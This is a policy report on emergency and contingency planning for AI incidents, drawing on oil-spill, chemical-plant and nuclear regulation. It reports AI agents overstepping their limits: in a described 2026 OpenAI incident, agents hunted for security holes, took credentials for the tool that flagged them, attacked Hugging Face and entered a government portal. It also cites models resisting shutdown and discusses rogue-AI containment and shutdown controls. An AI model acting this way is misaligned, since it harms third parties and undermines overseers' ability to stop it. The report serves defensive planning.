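Smaller operators have lighter duties. The eCFR's *Response plan development and evaluation criteria for nontank vessels* requires a cargo ship that can carry 2,500 barrels of oil or more to have salvage and firefighting help under contract. A somewhat smaller ship needs only the provider's written consent to be named in its plan. A similar arrangement might suit a small AI developer that can't afford to retain a response firm.

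One oil-spill rule would be particularly useful for AI. If a contractor sends a terminal's equipment to a distant spill, the local Coast Guard commander may decide that the terminal's plan is no longer valid and limit how much oil it transfers. Under a similar rule, an AI developer would have to run fewer agents whenever its monitoring was down or its response team was busy with another incident.

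### The plan for the Gulf of Mexico

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon killed 11 people. The well, which BP operated under about 1,500 metres of water, released oil for 87 days. The Minerals Management Service, the federal regulator of offshore drilling, had approved BP's response plan.

According to the plan, BP's contractors could recover nearly 500,000 barrels of oil a day, roughly eight times the 62,000 or so barrels a day that the well released at its peak. Responders eventually used 835 skimmers, but the government estimated that these collected only about 3% of the oil. The plan's figure made little allowance for oil spreading and breaking up before skimmers reach it.

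Mother Jones (2010) reported that the 583-page plan listed sea lions, seals, sea otters and walruses among the wildlife a spill might affect, although none of them live in the Gulf. Congressional investigators found that four other oil companies had filed nearly identical plans, three of which also mentioned walruses. These errors suggest that neither the companies nor the regulator had read the plans closely.

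More seriously, the plan contained nothing on how to cope with a deepwater blowout, according to *Did Anyone Actually Read BP's Oil Spill Response Plan?* by the campaign group Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility. *Oil Spill Response and Containment* explains that the industry's only proven way to contain such a well quickly was to close the blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the wellhead. When that failed, BP's one tested alternative was to drill a relief well, which takes months, so its engineers had to adapt or invent other devices while the oil flowed. On 15 July they stopped the flow with a capping stack, a second set of valves lowered onto the well.

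President Obama's commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill concluded in January 2011 that investment in containment had not kept pace with the industry's move into deep water. Responders used the same basic tools as after the Exxon Valdez spill 21 years earlier. The government then began requiring deepwater drillers to show that they could obtain containment equipment, and in 2016 it issued a formal rule requiring access to capping stacks and related equipment. Oil companies now share the cost of keeping this equipment ready near the Gulf.

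BP's contractors could collect some of the oil, but BP had nothing ready to stop the flow. An AI developer could make the same mistake by hiring excellent investigators without building a way to halt its agents. OpenAI began building tools to stop a whole class of tests at once only after the July attack.

### Five ways to restrain an AI system

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes what a developer could do about a model that turns out to be dangerous after release. The measures range from blocking one user to destroying the model, and a developer can combine them. The table regroups them into five steps. The speeds are rough estimates that assume the operator has already built and tested the controls.

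| Measure | Who can do it | How fast | What it breaks | When it cannot work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict users: block accounts, limit requests, or serve only an approved list | The developer or a company that resells access | Minutes | Service for harmless users who fall under the restriction | No outside user is involved, or attackers take over approved accounts |
| Remove tools and permissions, such as web access or credentials | The developer, the business running the agent, or the owner of a system it can reach | Minutes for known credentials; days for hidden ones | Tasks that agents have half finished | The model's answers are themselves the danger |
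| Cut computing power | Whoever controls the machines | Minutes to hours | Other work on the same machines | Copies run elsewhere |
| Return to an earlier model | The developer, or a customer that can choose its version | Minutes if the old model is still running; otherwise hours or days | Products adjusted to the newer model | The earlier model has the same fault |
| Stop the system | The developer and every company that hosts it | Minutes for one service; days if nobody has a list of copies | Everything built on the model | Others hold the weights |

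O'Brien and colleagues illustrate user restrictions with an invented company that raises its hourly limit on customer requests. The higher limit makes autonomous agents practical for the first time, and some users use them for political sabotage and industrial espionage. The company restores the old limit for several months while it identifies the attackers, exempting only approved safety-critical customers, such as emergency services. This slows the service for most customers without cutting anyone off.

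In the second scenario, attackers defeat another company's filters faster than it can repair them, and its model gives out instructions for making airborne rabies. The company considers keeping the service open for approved customers, but withdraws the model from everyone because the attackers could break into those customers' accounts. An approved list is therefore a good way to limit the damage from a shutdown only if the accounts on it are secure.

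A developer could try to avoid both measures by training the dangerous ability out of the model, but this is more plausibly a repair to make before restarting than a way to stop an emergency. O'Brien and colleagues include the option but caution that the usual training method steers a model away from dangerous answers without removing the underlying capability. The developer would also have to test the result.

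The 2023 framework mainly concerns models that outside customers use. In July 2026 the agents were working for OpenAI itself, so blocking customers would not have stopped them. OpenAI had to remove the agents' permissions, which was harder than a reader of the framework might expect. A developer can quickly revoke the permissions it granted, but it needs good records to find any that its agents obtained for themselves.

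Returning to an earlier model also takes preparation, because the developer must still have the old weights and enough free machines to run them. O'Brien and colleagues add that the developer may also have to withdraw earlier versions if it cannot tell whether they share the problem. OpenAI's last shutdown in July, of a saved version from the prototype's family, was an example.

### Who may stop it, and when it may restart

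Some harms happen too quickly for staff to meet and decide on a response. O'Brien and colleagues suggest automatic responses where the threat and its threshold are clear, such as a filter that blocks instructions for making a pathogen. For unexpected threats, staff need the authority to act even if no threshold has been crossed. O'Brien and colleagues describe the cord that any worker on a Toyota production line can pull to halt it. Similar authority would have let OpenAI's on-call staff stop the run on 27 June without first proving that the agents' behaviour was dangerous.

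With a shared stop, employees may halt expensive work needlessly, but this seems tolerable if a brief pause loses little work. An attacker who gains control of the stop can also shut the service down at will, which is a reason to require two people for a complete shutdown while letting one person pause a single run.

The shutdown control must also be out of the system's reach. Gruetzemacher cites experiments from 2025 in which models resisted shutdown, and OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the tool that had flagged them. If the stop command uses the same network and credentials as the agents, they might disable it, deliberately or by accident. A separate network, or a switch that cuts power to the machines, would be safer.

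Work since 2023 has paid more attention to what happens after containment. Gruetzemacher distinguishes containing a system from neutralizing the threat, which means removing whatever made the system dangerous. If responders lift containment before neutralizing the threat, they recreate the conditions in which the accident began. He is writing about catastrophes, but OpenAI's restart on 7 July went wrong in much the same way, with agents still inclined to look for security holes.

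O'Brien and colleagues include one measure for this stage, a ban on putting the model back into use until an independent reviewer approves. The ban would delay some harmless restarts, but responders who have spent several days repairing a system are poorly placed to judge whether the repair worked, especially if the company loses money every hour the system is off.

### Copies beyond the operator's reach

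A developer can shut down only the copies of a model that it controls or can persuade others to stop running. If a cloud company runs the model, the developer needs a contract that lets it order a shutdown at any hour, and the cloud company needs a way to check that the order is genuine. O'Brien and colleagues note that companies providing the computing hardware may have unique leverage over monitoring and shutdown. They also advise developers to be careful about giving partners any access to the model's weights.

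They consider their restrictions largely unenforceable for openly released models. A download site can remove the file, but that only slows the spread of new copies. Stolen weights are worse in one respect, because the developer has no public page on which to warn the people running them. In both cases, a cloud company might still recognise a dangerous customer and cut off that customer's access to its machines.

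A released or stolen model can also endanger companies other than its developer. In the rabies scenario, the attackers develop their methods on a rival company's leaked model. The company under attack later obtains a copy and uses it to train better defences. A developer whose weights are stolen or leaked could help other companies defend themselves by promptly telling them which safeguards the model can defeat.

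### The danger of switching off

Shutting down a model can itself cause an emergency. O'Brien and colleagues warn that in some industries a shutdown could lead to deaths or serious economic harm. As customers hand over more work to the model, both this danger and the pressure on the developer to keep it running increase.

Two early withdrawals were relatively easy because hardly anyone had come to rely on the models. In 2016, Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within 16 hours of release, after it began producing offensive messages. In 2022, Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific writing, three days after release because it invented facts. O'Brien and colleagues fear that companies will hesitate longer to withdraw a model that thousands of other products use, especially if customers might move to a less cautious competitor.

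A working fallback therefore protects the customer and can also make it easier to shut a model down. Gruetzemacher argues that officials will authorise drastic containment more readily if they know that society can cope with it. The same presumably applies to an executive deciding whether to cut off 200 hospitals. If the hospitals can manage for two days without the model, the executive can stop it on suspicion, when they may otherwise have waited for proof.

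O'Brien and colleagues want developers and safety-critical customers to agree on fallbacks in their contracts. The customer might stay on an approved list, return to an earlier model, or use ordinary software or human staff. The contract would also let the developer impose emergency restrictions, so that fear of a lawsuit doesn't delay those restrictions.

Human staff can be an unreliable fallback. People forget how to do work they have not done for years, and a hospital that has cut its records office cannot quickly rehire the staff. Gruetzemacher lists this loss of skills as one way people could gradually lose control of AI. For a few tasks, such as deciding whether to launch a nuclear weapon, O'Brien and colleagues think it may be safer to limit the use of AI than to rely on a fallback.

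Windsurf, which makes programming software, had to use its fallbacks in June 2025. According to the company, Anthropic cut off most of its direct access to the Claude models with less than five days' notice. Windsurf bought access through other firms that hosted Claude, but they lacked enough capacity. It also let customers connect their own Anthropic accounts and offered Google's Gemini model at a discount. These alternatives did not fully replace the lost service. Anthropic acted for commercial rather than safety reasons, and an emergency stop would have come with less notice.

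A developer can withdraw any model except one that a customer has downloaded. This makes open weights impossible to recall in an emergency, but it also makes them a dependable fallback for customers with their own machines and staff to run them. Hugging Face relied on a downloaded model in July, when commercial models refused to process its attack records.

### What European users must already prepare

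European banks, insurers and other financial firms already have legal duties of this kind. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, covers their dependence on computer systems and their suppliers. It defines technology services to include digital and data services supplied on a continuing basis, so it would ordinarily cover an AI model that a bank uses over the internet.

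DORA requires a financial firm to have a continuity policy, backups, and plans for response and recovery. If a supplier supports a "critical or important" function, roughly one whose failure would seriously damage the firm's finances or services, the firm must also plan how to leave that supplier. It must identify alternatives and plan how to move the work and data to another supplier or back in-house without disrupting customers. It must also consider whether it depends too heavily on one supplier. For these functions, the contract must provide a transition period during which the supplier keeps the service running.

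A transition period gives a bank time to leave a supplier that raises its prices or slowly goes out of business, but it does not help if a developer has to stop a dangerous model within minutes. The bank should not be able to use its contract to keep such a model running, so it needs a temporary fallback that starts immediately as well as a plan for a permanent exit.

The EU's NIS2 directive, a cybersecurity law that member states apply through their own legislation, covers many other users, including larger hospitals, energy companies and central government bodies. It requires measures for business continuity, crisis management and supply chain security, but is less detailed than DORA about leaving a supplier. A hospital could comply by keeping a good backup of its records, even if it has no one who can do the model's work, unless the national authority asks about this.

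Both laws place the main burden on the user, sensibly, since the user knows which tasks cannot wait. But the user does not know how the developer would carry out a shutdown, how many versions it would withdraw or how much warning it would give. The developer could provide this information in advance in its emergency plan. Neither law was written with the emergency withdrawal of an AI model in mind, so users would probably have to ask for the information in their contracts.

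### A bank loses its model

Suppose a bank uses one developer's model to answer 6,000 customer enquiries a day. At 11:00 the developer withdraws the whole family of models without notice, and restoring them will take ten days. The figures are invented.

The bank's software first switches to the previous version of the model, as programmed. That fails too, because the developer has withdrawn the whole model family. This fallback would have worked if only the latest update were faulty, but not if the versions shared a fault.

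Next the bank turns to its staff. An employee needs six minutes per enquiry:

6,000 enquiries × 6 minutes = 36,000 minutes, or 600 hours a day

That is 75 people working eight-hour shifts, but the bank can move only 25 from other duties. They provide 200 hours a day, enough for 2,000 enquiries. The bank's plan has already sorted enquiries by urgency, and only 1,500 a day are urgent, such as lost cards, blocked payments and suspected fraud. The staff can answer all of these and 500 others.

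The remaining 4,000 go to a second developer's model. The bank has tested this model less thoroughly, so it lets the model explain products and opening hours but not change accounts. Some customers get a poorer answer or have to wait for a person, but nobody has to wait ten days to block a stolen card.

The weak point is the second developer's capacity, because other banks have lost the same model and may turn to the same replacement within the hour. Unless the bank has paid to reserve capacity, it may face a long wait. Oil companies have a similar problem when several of them name the same contractor, but the Coast Guard can limit a terminal's work when its equipment is away. A financial supervisor could ask how many banks name the same fallback and whether that supplier could serve them all at once, though this would be a new use of the supervisor's powers.

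After ten days the developer restores the model. The bank should test it again before giving it access to accounts, because the repair may have changed how it behaves. If the bank no longer trusts the developer, it can carry out the exit plan that DORA requires.

### When the operator's own means fail

If copies of a dangerous system spread to machines that no operator controls, the remaining options belong mainly to governments. According to Gruetzemacher, an advanced AI system would need data centres, networks, electricity, factories and robots to keep operating on a global scale. Governments could try to cut off its access to any of these, but people also need most of them. He warns that losing the digital infrastructure could cause a supply-chain catastrophe and losing electricity could endanger billions of people.

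*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, RAND, 2025) examines three extreme measures, chosen because a country could in principle carry them out alone and quickly. The first is a nuclear explosion high above the earth, whose electromagnetic pulse can damage electronics over a vast area. An American test over the Pacific in 1962 put out streetlights in Hawaii, nearly 900 miles away. A pulse strong enough to disable data centres could also disable hospitals and the power grid, and other nuclear states might take the explosion for the start of a war.

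The second measure is to shut down the global internet. A rogue system could copy itself to any server it could reach, so stopping it might mean disabling large parts of the internet, according to a Vox article on Vermeer's research. No single authority can shut the internet down, and engineers designed it to route traffic around failures. A shutdown would also stop payments, deliveries and emergency services. Gruetzemacher adds that dormant copies might survive on devices and restart once connections returned.

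The third is to send specialised AI programs after the rogue one. This would do less damage initially, but someone would have to build programs that could defeat an advanced system and be confident of controlling them afterwards. *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (Deep News, 2025) reports that the study found none of the three reliable, and that all carried enormous uncertainty and collateral damage.

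These extreme measures are for a threat far beyond anything that developers reported in 2026, and some specialists doubt that one will ever arise. A developer can build a separate stop control and list every copy of its model for a tiny fraction of what one day without the internet would cost. Gruetzemacher considers automatic circuit breakers practical now, with relatively little political difficulty, whereas the extreme measures would need national security authorisation.

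A government would also have to know whose system it was fighting before using any of these measures. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, participants played senior American security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and correct attribution emerged as key to shaping the international response. Attribution was slow after the Hugging Face attack, even though OpenAI was willing to cooperate once it knew. By searching complete records of what each agent did, someone on call might have identified the source while OpenAI could still stop the attack by ending its own test.

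## Joint planning with public authorities

An AI company that loses control of its agents can stop its own machines, but it can't order a hospital to disconnect from a network or send a warning to every phone in a city. Public authorities can do both if they know early enough what they are dealing with. Industrial law therefore requires the operator to write a plan for its own site and the authorities to write an off-site plan using facts the operator must give them.

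### Two plans for one accident

Under Article 12 of the European Union's chemical directive, the operator must consult its staff, including long-term subcontractors, on the internal plan. The authority has two years to write the external plan. People who might be affected by an accident must be able to comment early on the external plan, but the article doesn't give them that right for the internal plan.

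An annex to the European Union's directive lists what each plan must contain. Many of the entries come in pairs:

| Operator's plan | Authorities' plan |
|---|---|
| Who can start the plan and who directs the work on site | Who can start the plan and who directs the work off site |
| How to warn the authorities early, what the first warning contains, and how details will follow | How to receive the warning and call people out |
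| How the operator will help outside the fence | How the emergency services will help inside it |
| What to do about foreseeable events, and with what equipment | How to respond off site to the accidents in the operator's safety report, including any that spread to neighbouring sites |

The entry on warnings is especially relevant to AI. The operator decides beforehand what the first message must contain, on the assumption that it will be incomplete. OpenAI had no such arrangement with Services Australia and spent almost four weeks preparing a full account of the Medicare breach.

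The weak point of the European system is the external plan, which public authorities must prepare. A new site must have its internal plan ready before it opens, but the authority has two years from receiving the operator's information to complete the external plan, so the site can operate for some time without one. Some authorities also fell behind. At the end of 2014, under the previous version of the directive, 407 upper-tier sites had no external plan, according to an implementation report reproduced by Certifico. The Joint Research Centre's *Emergency response planning for chemical accident hazards* acknowledges that the planning duties are a considerable challenge for authorities.

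Two years would be much too long for AI, since a developer may release several models in that time. An authority would do better to keep a standing plan for each kind of emergency and have developers update the facts in it whenever they start using a new model.

### The American local committee

In the United States, a local committee is responsible for the off-site plan. Under the *Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know* chapter of the U.S. Code, enacted in 1986, each governor appoints a state commission, which appoints local emergency planning committees. Each committee must include elected officials, police, firefighters, hospital and transport staff, journalists, community groups and operators. It must hold public meetings on the plan and respond to comments.

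Each facility names an emergency coordinator, who takes part in the planning and helps decide when to put the plan into effect. The U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* title also requires the operator to tell the committee promptly about relevant changes at the site and to answer its requests for information. The committee's plan covers evacuation routes, emergency equipment, ways to estimate which people a release would affect, and nearby places at extra risk, such as hospitals.

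The state commission reviews the plan but can only recommend changes. After public notice and comment, it can also extend the planning duties to facilities not covered by the ordinary thresholds. A similar power would let an AI authority include a developer that trains a dangerous model with less computing power than the law's threshold.

### What the firefighters in West did not know

On the evening of 17 April 2013, a fire broke out at a fertilizer company in the small town of West, Texas. The building held ammonium nitrate, a fertilizer that does not burn but can explode in a fire. About thirty tons of it exploded, killing 15 people and injuring more than 260, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Chemical Safety Board to Vote on Final Report* (2016). Twelve of the dead were emergency responders.

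The firefighters knew about the company's ammonia tanks from earlier leaks, but were not alert to the danger of an explosion. *West Fertilizer Company Fire and Explosion* (2016), the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's full investigation, describes how the county's planning system had missed the company. The county formed its local planning committee in 1992, and it met four times a year, but the company did not appear on any meeting's attendance list in more than 21 years. The company was also missing from the section of the county's emergency plan meant to identify every regulated facility, although it reported 34,000 pounds of ammonia, 68 times the threshold for planning.

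The county committee had misread an exemption. The law lets retailers leave fertilizer held for sale to their final customers out of annual inventory reports, but it does not exempt that fertilizer from emergency planning. The committee thought the exemption covered both, and reported that the state commission agreed. The company did list its ammonium nitrate in its inventory report for 2012, so the information was apparently in official files, but nobody used it to write instructions for fire crews.

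There had been a small warning two months earlier, when the company burned some pallets and brush without telling the neighbouring school. The principal saw the fire and called the emergency number. The dispatcher did not mention a planned burn either, and the school evacuated. The Board suggests the company could have shared its plans through the committee.

Fire crews in two other Texas towns chose not to stay and fight fertilizer fires. At a fertilizer plant in Bryan in 2009, firefighters learned that a welder had accidentally heated a bin of ammonium nitrate. They let the building burn, and more than 80,000 people evacuated. In Athens in 2014, the fire chief ordered his crew to retreat from a burning fertilizer store and began clearing the area around it. After the West disaster, his department had made the owner keep a diesel tractor out of the building because fuel can make ammonium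 nitrate more likely to explode. Neither fire caused an explosion or a serious injury.

The crews in Bryan and Athens knew what might explode and withdrew, but this doesn't prove that an entry in the county plan would have saved the responders in West. The Board also lists poor training and the lack of an incident command system among the contributing factors, and the official guidance on such fires was vague. One widely used handbook told crews to flood large fires "from a distance" without defining the distance.

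An AI developer could repeat the mistake even while sending the government many documents. A long annual report on a model's risks would not help an official who needs to know, during an emergency, which machines the model is running on and who can stop it.

### The finished reactor at Shoreham

Public authorities on Long Island stayed away from joint planning, as the operator did in West, Texas. The Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) built the Shoreham nuclear plant in Suffolk County, 55 miles from New York City. To run it at full power, the company needed an emergency plan that satisfied the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Such a plan would normally rely on county police, roads and schools.

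In a filing among the NRC's records, LILCO appealed to the county to "resume joint planning", but the appeal failed. The county legislature resolved that no local plan could protect residents in a serious accident, and the state also refused to take part. *Evacuation planning for Lilco's Shoreham plant*, an article in IEEE Spectrum, reports that they considered any plan impossible to carry out because of Long Island's geography. The island has water on three sides and heavy traffic even on a normal day.

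LILCO then wrote an off-site plan to be carried out mostly by its own employees. Federal agencies arranged to test it on 13 February 1986, with federal staff standing in for the absent local officials. The county responded with a law that made it a crime to play the role of those officials. In *Shoreham Nuclear Plant*, a memorandum, White House lawyer Roberts (1986) explained that the government's options were awkward because President Reagan had promised in 1984 not to favour imposing federal authority over local objections to an evacuation plan. Roberts argued that the promise did not protect the county's law, because the county was rejecting every plan and every test rather than raising specific objections to one plan.

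In 1987 the NRC changed its rules to let it license a plant based on the company's own emergency plan if local governments refused to cooperate. It granted Shoreham a full-power licence in 1989. By then LILCO had agreed to hand the plant to a state agency for one dollar. The company had spent 22 years and more than $5 billion on it, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #74*. The reactor had run at 5% power in tests, as the American Nuclear Society's *Showdown at Shoreham* notes, but never sold any electricity. The Los Angeles Times (1988), reporting an earlier version of the deal, said it would be the first time a completed American nuclear station would be scrapped before it opened.

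One can read this as a form of democratic consent. The people near a plant bear the risk, and an evacuation depends on their police officers, bus drivers and teachers. If the officials who would direct the evacuation believe it can't succeed, a federal licence does not make it workable. The planned test had the same weakness, because federal agencies told the stand-ins for county officials not to make decisions or take command. The test could show how LILCO would work with those officials, but not whether they could evacuate the population.

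The other reading is that a county used an emergency planning rule to veto a power station, even though Congress had given the decision on reactor safety to the NRC. In a letter to the county, federal lawyers pointed out that communities around more than 100 other plants had taken part in emergency exercises. The county's refusal could also have left its residents with a worse plan if the plant had opened. Dislike of LILCO also played a part. After a storm in 1985, parts of eastern Long Island had no power for up to two weeks, according to the Long Island Press. The newspaper also quotes Richard Kessel, who later chaired the Long Island Power Authority, as saying that the plant would have operated if the state had not made its deal with LILCO, which implies that the county's refusal delayed the plant but the negotiated purchase stopped it.

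Roberts's distinction is useful, but it doesn't settle the argument, because an authority that honestly believes no plan can work has no narrower objection to make. The greater failure was timing, since anyone could have studied the island's roads before LILCO spent $5 billion. In fairness to LILCO, the NRC didn't require an adequate plan for a licence until 1980, when construction was well under way.

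No county has to evacuate when an AI model fails, so a local veto is less likely. But a national agency could cause a similar deadlock by never answering a developer's request to plan jointly. A law could set a deadline for the agency to take part or object with reasons, and require the developer to finish its own plan either way. This proposal is inferred from the dispute over the Shoreham nuclear plant, and no AI law is known to include it.

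### China's emergency system

China has added AI to its existing emergency planning system. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as matters for "mass monitoring and prevention". In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) take this as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering AI catastrophes as well as ordinary software failures.

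Chinese emergency law, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, divides emergency management into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring for early signs, response, and rebuilding. In September 2025, the standards committee TC260 issued a guide that applies these phases to companies offering generative AI. The guide sorts incidents, including cyberattacks that use AI and tampering with models, into ten categories and four levels of severity. It also recommends automatic monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs.

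The guide is a set of recommended practices. Zhang and colleagues observe that China's existing measures mainly address harmful content and security problems. They propose adding frontier safety policies, in which a developer states which dangerous capabilities it will test for and which safeguards it will adopt if a model has them. A company would need such a policy, and its model would have to pass tests for dangerous capabilities, before the government registered the model for public use.

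Under the proposal, the authorities would learn more about a model before an accident, but this would only partly meet a contingency planning duty. Zhang and colleagues compare their main interest to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes, and accept that safety policies mostly serve the first two phases. For the response phase, they suggest other measures, such as restricting access to a dangerous model and having computing companies suspend the machines it needs to spread. Registration is also limited to services for the public, so a prototype that a company uses only internally, like the one at OpenAI, could apparently go unregistered.

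Early in 2026, Chinese authorities responded to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that had spread quickly through the country's technology companies and local governments. The national computer emergency team warned that it might misinterpret an instruction and delete emails or important production data. Regulators restricted its use in state-owned companies and government agencies, and an industry alliance told users to monitor it and shut it down if it behaved abnormally. The authorities had to reach users directly, so an off-site plan for openly released AI needs a way to contact the organizations that run it.

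### Which authority plans for AI?

An American chemical plant's location determines which local committee it plans with, but an AI developer has several possible partners and no obvious choice among them. A state emergency office can coordinate police, hospitals and utilities within its state, but the harm may occur elsewhere. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps protect federal networks and critical infrastructure nationwide. AI security institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, understand the technology better than most officials, but testing a model is different from running an emergency response.

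In 2024, Wasil and colleagues called for officials to interview employees of frontier developers regularly, and suggested either CISA or the US AI Safety Institute for the job. They also urged the government to decide which agency was responsible for what, since an AI emergency could involve several departments, and noted that the National Preparedness Report did not cover AI risks. They proposed a new emergency unit to forecast dangerous capabilities, coordinate the departments and alert national security advisers.

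The think tank Chatham House proposes giving the AI institutes a formal role in crises because they already test models together and have agreements with leading developers that give them access other public bodies lack. It concedes that governments would have to settle rivalries between the institutes and existing authorities, and secure the institutes' funding and political legitimacy. It also wants governments to prepare emergency powers, such as the power to demand data quickly or temporarily restrict a system. These powers would take effect when a defined trigger occurs and remain subject to the courts.

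An institute would make a good technical adviser, but the choice of lead authority should probably depend on the type of harm. The table below illustrates one possible arrangement, which no source proposes.

| Emergency | Who might lead for the public | What they would need to know beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Police, with health authorities if the threat is biological | What the model can help a criminal do; how quickly the developer can search its account records |
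| Theft of weights | Cybersecurity and counter-intelligence agencies | What hardware a thief needs to run the model; which safeguards the thief could remove |
| Loss of control | Cybersecurity agency, with an AI institute advising | Where the model runs; what its agents can reach; how to recognise their traffic; who can stop them |
| Sudden loss of service | Regulators of the affected industries | Which critical customers depend on the model; how long a shutdown could last |

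In the first hour of an incident, nobody may know which row of the table applies. Hugging Face's staff saw an intrusion but did not know whose model was behind it. The developer and the victim should therefore both be able to call one office that passes the case to the right lead, even if four agencies wrote the detailed plans.

Developers have promised to share some information but have not been very precise about who will receive it. Zhang and colleagues quote Anthropic's commitment to notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" about models that need stronger security, and Google DeepMind's commitment to inform "appropriate government authorities" when a model reaches a critical capability level. The European code of practice is more useful for planning because it calls for developers to estimate when they will build models beyond their current highest risk tier, which gives the authorities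 time to prepare.

### Secrets, borders and the person on call

Chatham House points out that private companies hold most of the information about what AI systems can do and how they fail. Some of that information would help criminals steal or misuse a model if it spread, such as a list of the machines that hold the model's weights or a description of its weakest safeguards.

Chemical law handles a similar problem by giving different readers different levels of detail. Under Article 14 of the European Union's directive, the public can request an upper-tier site's safety report. If part of the report is confidential, the authorities must still release an amended version, such as a summary, that describes the general hazards and the possible effects on people and the environment. Anyone likely to be affected by an accident must also receive clear instructions on what to do, at least every five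 years and without having to ask. For AI, the public version might tell a hospital how to disconnect from a model and where to find official warnings, while only the developer and a few officials would hold the full list of machines.

Giving officials a copy of a developer's shutdown plans creates a security risk. OpenAI's agent got into a government portal in June 2026 and nobody in the government noticed, so an agency that kept every developer's plans on one ordinary server would create an attractive target. The developer could hold some of the information until an emergency, if the agency has tested a way to get it at any hour. The agency must have the developer's contact details from the start.

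Joint planning is more complicated when an accident could cross a border. In Europe, a country with a chemical site where an accident could harm a neighbouring country must give that neighbour enough information to make its own emergency plan. If the host country decides that a site near the border needs no external plan because an accident could not reach the other side, it must explain that decision to the neighbour. In the United States, states can agree to form a joint planning district.

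Both methods require identifying the neighbour beforehand. Before June, Australia had no particular reason to expect trouble from an OpenAI agent researching medical spending, and the next agent might enter a system in any other country. A developer can't write a joint plan with nearly 200 governments, but it could plan in detail with its home authority and the countries where its models run, and keep a current list of emergency contacts for the rest. Chatham House favours cross-border teams of technical experts, starting with allied countries that already share intelligence, and sees the international network of AI institutes as their most likely host. Teams of allies seem achievable, but they would leave out many countries where an agent could do harm. For those countries, Chatham House's other proposal may be more realistic: back-channels between governments, modelled on the Cold War hotline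 between Washington and Moscow.

The easiest part of joint planning is naming a contact on each side. The European directive requires the operator's plan to give the name or position of the person who deals with the off-site authority, and the American act requires a facility coordinator. An AI developer should name a position that is staffed at all hours, because an individual may be asleep or may have left the company. Whoever is on duty needs permission to share incomplete information without first asking an executive. The government's contact needs the same round-the-clock cover and a list of the agencies to call next, since Services Australia took four days to pass OpenAI's message to the national cyber security centre.

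## Exercises and revision of plans

Operators must call a plan's 24-hour contact to find out whether anyone answers. Industrial regulators therefore require operators to test their plans, and these tests range from a round of phone calls to a two-day exercise.

### Four kinds of test

The simplest test is a notification check. EPA's *Risk Management Program Emergency Response Exercises* (2026) suggests that staff call every contact in the plan, say at the start and end of each call that it is an exercise, and record who answered and when. This finds wrong numbers and unclear messages. A test email to the public inbox at Services Australia would have shown that staff read it only once a day, although OpenAI had no reason to test that address before June. A notification check can't show what the person who answers would do next.

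In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through a hypothetical accident. This costs little and quickly exposes disagreements about who decides what. But nobody touches the equipment, so a participant can promise to shut down a model without discovering that it would take ten days to find every copy.

A functional drill has staff carry out one task for real, such as starting a backup generator or revoking a set of credentials. It measures how long the task takes, which a tabletop exercise cannot do. Because it covers only one task, it won't show how tasks affect one another, for example whether revoking the credentials also locks out the responders.

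In a full exercise, the operator and the authorities carry out much of the plan together, with people and equipment in place. Of all exercises, this is the closest to a real accident, but it is expensive. Participants also usually know the date, so the best people tend to be on duty that day.

### How often operators must test

| Operators | Test | Minimum frequency |
|---|---|---|
| US nuclear plants | Full exercise with state and local authorities | Every two years |
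| Upper-tier chemical sites in the EU | Test of the internal and external plans | Every three years |
| US chemical sites under EPA's program | Notification exercise | Every year |
| US chemical sites that respond with their own staff | Tabletop exercise | Every three years, the first before 21 December 2026 |
| US chemical sites that respond with their own staff | Field exercise, with people and equipment deployed | Every ten years, the first by 15 March 2027, unless local responders agree in writing that this is impractical |
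| US oil terminals | Notification exercise | Every three months |
| US oil terminals | Tabletop exercise for the spill management team | Every year, with a worst-case spill at least once in three years |
| US oil terminals | Deployment of equipment | Twice a year for the terminal's own equipment, once for a contractor's |

The schedule for oil spill exercises comes from the Coast Guard's rules and the National Preparedness for Response Exercise Program. Each year, a terminal must hold at least one unannounced exercise, in which participants don't know the exact date, time or scenario beforehand.

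The EPA requirements for tabletop and field exercises may change before most sites have to meet them. The agency introduced these requirements in 2017 and revised them in 2024. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), proposed in February 2026, would change the 2024 rule, including its provisions on exercises. According to Mondaq's *RMP Rulemaking Redux* (2026), EPA expected to publish the final rule in late 2026, close to the first deadline for tabletop exercises.

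Ten years is a long interval between field exercises. A shift supervisor could work at a chemical plant for nine years without taking part in one.

### From scenario to repeat test

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) evaluates how state and local authorities perform in nuclear exercises, and the NRC evaluates the plant's operator. The exercise below is invented but follows both agencies' procedures.

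Before an exercise, FEMA and the participants agree on which actions people will carry out and which they will only simulate. A county might open a reception centre for evacuees without moving any residents. FEMA's *After Action Report/Improvement Plan Limerick Generating Station*, on a 2019 exercise in Pennsylvania, includes such an "extent of play" agreement.

During the exercise, controllers give the plant's crew simulated readings that show a leak, then a loss of cooling, then rising radiation. NRC rules require scenarios to vary enough that the crew can't anticipate what comes next. The crew declares a general emergency and notifies the state on time. State officials decide to evacuate three areas, but the county's warning message lists only two.

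FEMA gives a Level 1 finding, its more serious grade, to a failure that could leave the authorities unable to protect the public, and a Level 2 finding to one that would not endanger the public by itself. Residents of the third area would have stayed at home near a melting reactor, so this failure is a Level 1 finding. The county rewrites its message template, retrains its staff and repeats that part of the exercise with a new scenario. This time the message lists every area, and FEMA closes the finding.

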